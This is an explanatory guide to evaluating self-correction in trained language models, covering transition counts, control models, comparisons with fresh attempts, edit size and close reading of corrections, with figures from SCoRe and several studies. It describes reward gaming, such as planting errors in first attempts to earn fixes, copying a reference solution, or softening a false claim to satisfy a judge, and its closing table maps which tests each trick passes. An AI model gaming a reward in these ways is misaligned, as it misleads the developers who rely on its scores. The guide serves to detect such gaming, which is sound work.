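Testing a reward before training catches some faults, but developers also need to test the trained model. A model that puts easy errors in its first answers, or solves each problem again, can score well on second attempts without learning to correct its errors. The seven tests below are in the order an evaluator would run them.

### Count the four transitions

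The evaluator asks the model for a first attempt at each problem, then shows it that attempt with an instruction to correct any error. The instruction must not reveal whether the attempt was right. Each problem falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the first and second answers are each right.

The table gives these counts for SCoRe, calculated from the percentages that Kumar and colleagues published for 500 MATH problems and the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Self-Refine is a prompting method in which a model with no extra training writes feedback on its own answer and then revises the answer.

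| Test and model | Stays right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stays wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 184 | 79 | 23 | 214 | −56 |
| MATH, untrained with Self-Refine | 243 | 21 | 16 | 220 | −5 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 293 | 7 | 29 | 171 | +22 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 80 | 8 | 13 | 63 | +5 |
| HumanEval, untrained with Self-Refine | 70 | 18 | 16 | 60 | −2 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 81 | 5 | 25 | 53 | +20 |

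Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, or 78 problems. Most of that gain came from breaking fewer right answers, which accounts for 72 problems (14.4 points), while fixing more wrong answers accounts for only six (1.2 points). On HumanEval, most of the gain came from fixing more wrong programs, which accounts for 12 of the 15 problems gained (7.3 of 9.1 points).

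The 15.6 points also depend on how badly the untrained model responded to one prompt. With Self-Refine, the same model broke 21 right answers instead of 79. Compared with that result, SCoRe gained 27 problems, 13 from extra fixes and 14 from fewer breaks. Self-Refine made results worse on HumanEval, so evaluators should try several prompts on the untrained model and use the best one as the baseline.

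These counts are small enough that chance could explain some of the differences. A rough 95% margin for the difference between two counts is twice the square root of their sum. SCoRe's net gain of 22 problems on MATH has a margin of 2√(29 + 7) = 12, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The six extra fixes have a margin of 2√(29 + 23), or about 14, so the MATH results don't show that SCoRe made the model better at fixing errors. The 12 extra fixes on HumanEval have a margin of about 12, so that result is borderline. These margins account only for the choice of test problems, and would be wider if they included differences between training runs.

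Evaluators should also say what each percentage is a share of. Kumar and colleagues write that SCoRe fixes 14.5% of wrong answers and that the proportion of right answers it changes fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. The 14.5% is a share of wrong first attempts, but the other two figures are shares of all problems rather than of right first attempts, so they are not break rates.

#### Unreadable answers and grading errors

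Some apparent fixes are only changes of format. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes a simple precaution, which is to flag missing answers as invalid but still count them as wrong, so that they stay in the total. *The Calibration Floor* goes further and splits the change in accuracy into three parts:

- fixes minus breaks, where both answers are readable
- right answers gained, where only the second answer is readable
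- right answers lost, where only the first answer is readable

Suppose a model answers each problem twice. Where both answers are readable, it fixes five problems and breaks four. On another 16 problems, its first answer is unreadable and its second is right. The model gets a net 17 more problems right on its second try, but only one of those comes from a change in content. In five tests of two very large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, the net gain on problems where both answers were readable was exactly zero, although total accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points.

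Graders also reject some right answers. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, an audit of self-distillation, Qiu and Agarwal had language models recheck a sample of answers that an automatic verifier had marked wrong. These judges considered 16% to 65% of the clear cases right, depending on the size of the model that wrote the answers. It is therefore worth rechecking some of the "wrong" answers by hand before counting fixes and breaks.

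### Compare first attempts with a control model

A model that plants errors in its first attempts would look excellent in the transition counts because it would show many fixes and few breaks. To catch this, the evaluator needs a control model that starts from the same point and trains on the same data, but is rewarded only for single answers. Abbasloo and Cheng included such a control and reported first-answer accuracy separately.

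In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the control model got 61.8% of first attempts right and SCoRe got 60.0%, a difference of nine problems out of 500. This is too small to suggest planted errors, but a test of this size could also miss a modest drop. If two equally good models disagree on 10% of the problems, chance alone can produce a difference of almost 3 points.

A more sensitive check uses only problems that the control model solves almost every time. Real errors should be rare on these, so many wrong first attempts followed by easy repairs would be suspicious.

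The control model also shows how much correction helps in practice. A developer could skip revision and use the control model's single answer, which is right 61.8% of the time. SCoRe's second attempts are right 64.4% of the time, an advantage of 2.6 points, or 13 problems, but this requires generating a second answer to each problem.

Gains that seem to come from reflection can also come from better first answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on long solutions that state an answer and then keep checking it. They cut the solutions off after the first stated answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest versions than after training on the shortest. Better first answers contributed 3.75 of those points and later corrections only 0.3. However, Kang and colleagues had selected solutions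 that reached the right answer more than six times, so the extra text mostly confirmed right answers and gave the models little practice at repair.

### Compare second attempts with fresh attempts

A model can fix some wrong answers without any skill at correction. If it solves a problem half the time and has just failed it, it will still solve it half the time when it starts again. The fix rate is therefore evidence of correction only if it is higher than the success rate of fresh attempts at the same failed problems.

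Evaluators can also compare fresh attempts with revisions on all problems. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two answers, so the comparison needs more than two per problem. One strategy samples 2K fresh attempts, the other samples K first attempts and revises each one, and both choose their final answer by majority vote. Kumar and colleagues ran this comparison on SCoRe with 32 solutions per problem. Voting over fresh attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions for revisions raised it by 10.5.

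This is good evidence for SCoRe, but equal numbers of solutions don't mean equal computation, because the model must read a whole earlier attempt before each revision. The evaluator should also draw fresh attempts from the control model, because if the trained model plants errors, its own fresh attempts will be poor and revision will look more valuable than it is.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) matched computation more exactly, using models with no special training in correction. Its method revises a solution until a revision reproduces it exactly, then uses the remaining budget for a new solution. At the largest budget, the method equalled majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Every other method that used revision was less accurate. Revising improved the accuracy of individual solutions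 by 0.5 to 2.4 points, but majority voting collected about six times as many answers for the same computation. The method's advantage was speed, because a model can check copied text in parallel.

### Find out whether the revision uses the first attempt

A model may get its second attempt right by solving the problem from scratch, without using the first attempt. This still helps the user, but the model hasn't learned to find errors.

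*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared revising an answer with generating a new one on a multiple-choice mathematics test, using five older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Revision was no better than a new answer for four of the models and slightly worse for the fifth. People given the same task improved from 83% to 88%. The models could partly distinguish wrong answers from right ones, revising the wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often, but they rarely found the right replacement.

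Tao and colleagues then told the models which of their answers were wrong. Each question had four options, so a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected about 17%. But random guessing is a harsh baseline, because the questions a model gets wrong are likely to have more than one tempting wrong option. Fresh attempts at those questions would be a fairer comparison.

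They also argue that revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer. But a mathematics question already determines its answer, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that a model gains nothing by thinking longer. Extra computation can help without new information. For example, Stav and colleagues found that review removed most errors on satisfiability puzzles.

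Other experiments test separately whether a model notices an error and whether it can fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) collected 148 wrong solutions by Claude 3 Haiku to grade-school problems. The model recognised only 15 as wrong when asked whether they were correct, but fixed 43 when asked in a separate prompt to check and correct them. It therefore fixed at least 28 solutions that it had not recognised as wrong, which suggests that it was often solving the problems again. Li had no fresh attempts to compare the fixes with, and the model is now old.

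Qiu and Agarwal found a similar gap in the teacher models that recover better when they can see the reference solution. These teachers recovered from between 74.5% and 88.5% of errors, but they identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty partial solutions when asked whether the work was correct so far.

### Measure answer changes and edit size

The transition counts don't distinguish a wrong answer that stays the same from one that changes to another wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore record how often the final answer changes, separately for right and wrong first attempts, along with the edit-distance ratio. Bilal and colleagues found that 49% of first revisions under their method reproduced the whole solution exactly. Returning a right solution unchanged is the best outcome, so the important number is the share of wrong attempts that the model returns unchanged.

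Reasoning models often state an answer and then check it within the same response. Kang and colleagues examined 3,427 responses from each of eight such models, using a language model to find every answer in them. More than 90% of the checks kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly below 2%. The text after the first stated answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

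These figures understate how well the models correct errors, because many of the checks followed a right answer and there was nothing to fix. If 75% of first answers are right and checking raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, the model has fixed at least 12% of its wrong answers. The method also doesn't count errors that a model corrects before it first states an answer.

### Read the corrections

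The pasted attempt at the remainder problem would pass all the tests so far, even though its right answer follows a false statement. Someone has to read the second attempts to catch cases like this.

One of SCoRe's published examples shows that a model can fix its main error and still leave in a statement that contradicts its new answer. The task is to count the values a function can take when it rounds (−5/8)ˣ down to a whole number. The first attempt includes the false claim that the function takes every whole number up to 1, which would give infinitely many values. The second attempt includes the correct observation that the powers switch sign as they shrink, and it ends with the right values, 1, 0 and −1. But it also repeats the false claim almost word for word.

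Such problems are common even in carefully made corrections. Qiu and Agarwal audited 499 corrections by a 4-billion-parameter model, all of which reached the right answer. Another model judged the reasoning invalid in 80 of them and dependent on the reference solution in 36, together 23% of the total. The share was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Reading the corrections also shows what kind of change each one made. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined what two reasoning models did after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, each time by changing only the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues then took 62 uncorrected errors and prompted the models to explain the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change their strategy. This fixed 43 of them.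 But the prompt implies that the answer is wrong, and the experiment included no right answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers the prompt would spoil.

Readers should check every step that the final answer depends on, including any conclusion given without a derivation. In prose, they should check whether the false claim is gone, because a "Failed Fix" may only soften it. They should also check cases where the model abandoned a right answer. Abbasloo and Cheng had a jury of language models read 121 such cases, and the jury found no valid reason to switch in any of them.

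Even if an evaluator reads all 29 of SCoRe's fixes on MATH and finds no faulty reasoning, up to about 10% of the model's fixes in general could still contain it.

### Test new problems without the reference

The final test should match how people will use the model. It must use new problems, because the model may have memorised answers from training, and the prompt must not include the reference solution. The model should also be correcting its own errors, because models often handle other people's errors better.

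Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this difference by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He calculated a "blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot over 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced it by 76.0%. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not start doing so on their own.

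Part of the blind spot may come from the format. A model can end its own reply after an error, but a user's message requires a new response. Adding "Wait" to the reply makes stopping less natural. The result also concerns planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%, so changing who seems to have made the mistake is not enough for most natural errors.

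Evaluators can also use the word "Wait" as a control for correction training. If adding it makes the untrained model do as well as the trained one, training may only have taught the model to recheck its answers.

#### An audit of training on verified corrections

Qiu and Agarwal's audit tested whether good corrections teach a model to recover from errors. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on questions that the models sometimes solved and sometimes failed:

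1. GPT-5.6 Sol marked an error in a failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it, without giving the answer.
2. The Qwen3 model read the reference solution and the instruction, then continued correctly from the error.
3. Qiu and Agarwal kept the shortest continuation for each question that was right and didn't depend on the reference. This left 125 questions for the smaller model and 102 for the larger.
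4. They held out 25 and 20 of these questions for testing. They trained on the rest for 48 updates, replacing 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the ordinary self-distillation updates with fine-tuning on the corrections. They ran each version with three random seeds.
5. For the test, the model continued from an error on a held-out question without the reference or the instruction.

Training made the held-out corrections more predictable. With 100% corrections, the typical probability the model gave each token rose from 66% to 70% at 4 billion parameters, and from 66% to 68% at 8 billion. But the table shows that recovery did not reliably improve. The competition scores are averages over five tests.

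| Model and test | Untrained | 0% corrections | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, recovery from an error | 91.5% | 93.8% | 92.0% | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| 4 billion, competition problems | 60.4% | 60.2% | 58.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| 8 billion, recovery from an error | 86.3% | 88.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| 8 billion, competition problems | 62.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

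At both sizes, every version trained on corrections recovered less often than the version trained only by self-distillation. But the recovery test is too small and too easy to be conclusive. Each question is worth 4 or 5 points, and the untrained models already recovered most of the time. The 4-billion-parameter model failed in only 17 of 200 continuations, which left little room for improvement. The corrections also replaced other training rather than adding to it. A larger test on errors that models usually fail to recover from could give a different result.

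The drop on competition problems is clearer. At 4 billion parameters, the model scored 59.7% after fine-tuning on its own correct solutions and 53.2% after fine-tuning on corrections for the same questions, so repeated training on a few questions can't explain most of the decline. The corrections were the shortest available, so they may have taught the model to finish too soon. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 2.6% to 0.2%.

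The audit also shows why a method that uses reference solutions needs a control without them. When the teacher thought at length and the student answered directly, students whose teacher was given only the problem scored higher after 100 steps than those whose teacher was also given the solution. The difference was 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion.

### Which test exposes which failure

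The table assumes that an evaluator runs the tests as described above, with fresh attempts from the control model.

| What the model does | Test that exposes it | Tests it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Copies its first attempt | Transition counts, edit size | First-attempt comparison |
| Treats every attempt as wrong | Break rate | Edit size, any test that uses only wrong attempts |
| Plants errors in order to fix them | First-attempt comparison | Transition counts, edit size, reading |
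| Fixes only the format | Transition counts that separate unreadable answers | Accuracy before and after |
| Solves the problem again | Fresh attempts at equal compute | Transition counts, first-attempt comparison, edit size, reading |
| Changes its answer by guessing | Fresh attempts, reading | Answer-change rate, edit size |
| Adds the right answer after faulty steps | Reading | Transition counts, first-attempt comparison, edit size |
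| Copies from the reference | New problems without the reference | Transition counts and edit size with the reference in the prompt |
| Softens a false claim to satisfy a judge | Reading that checks whether the claim is still false | Edit size, transition counts that rely on the same judge |
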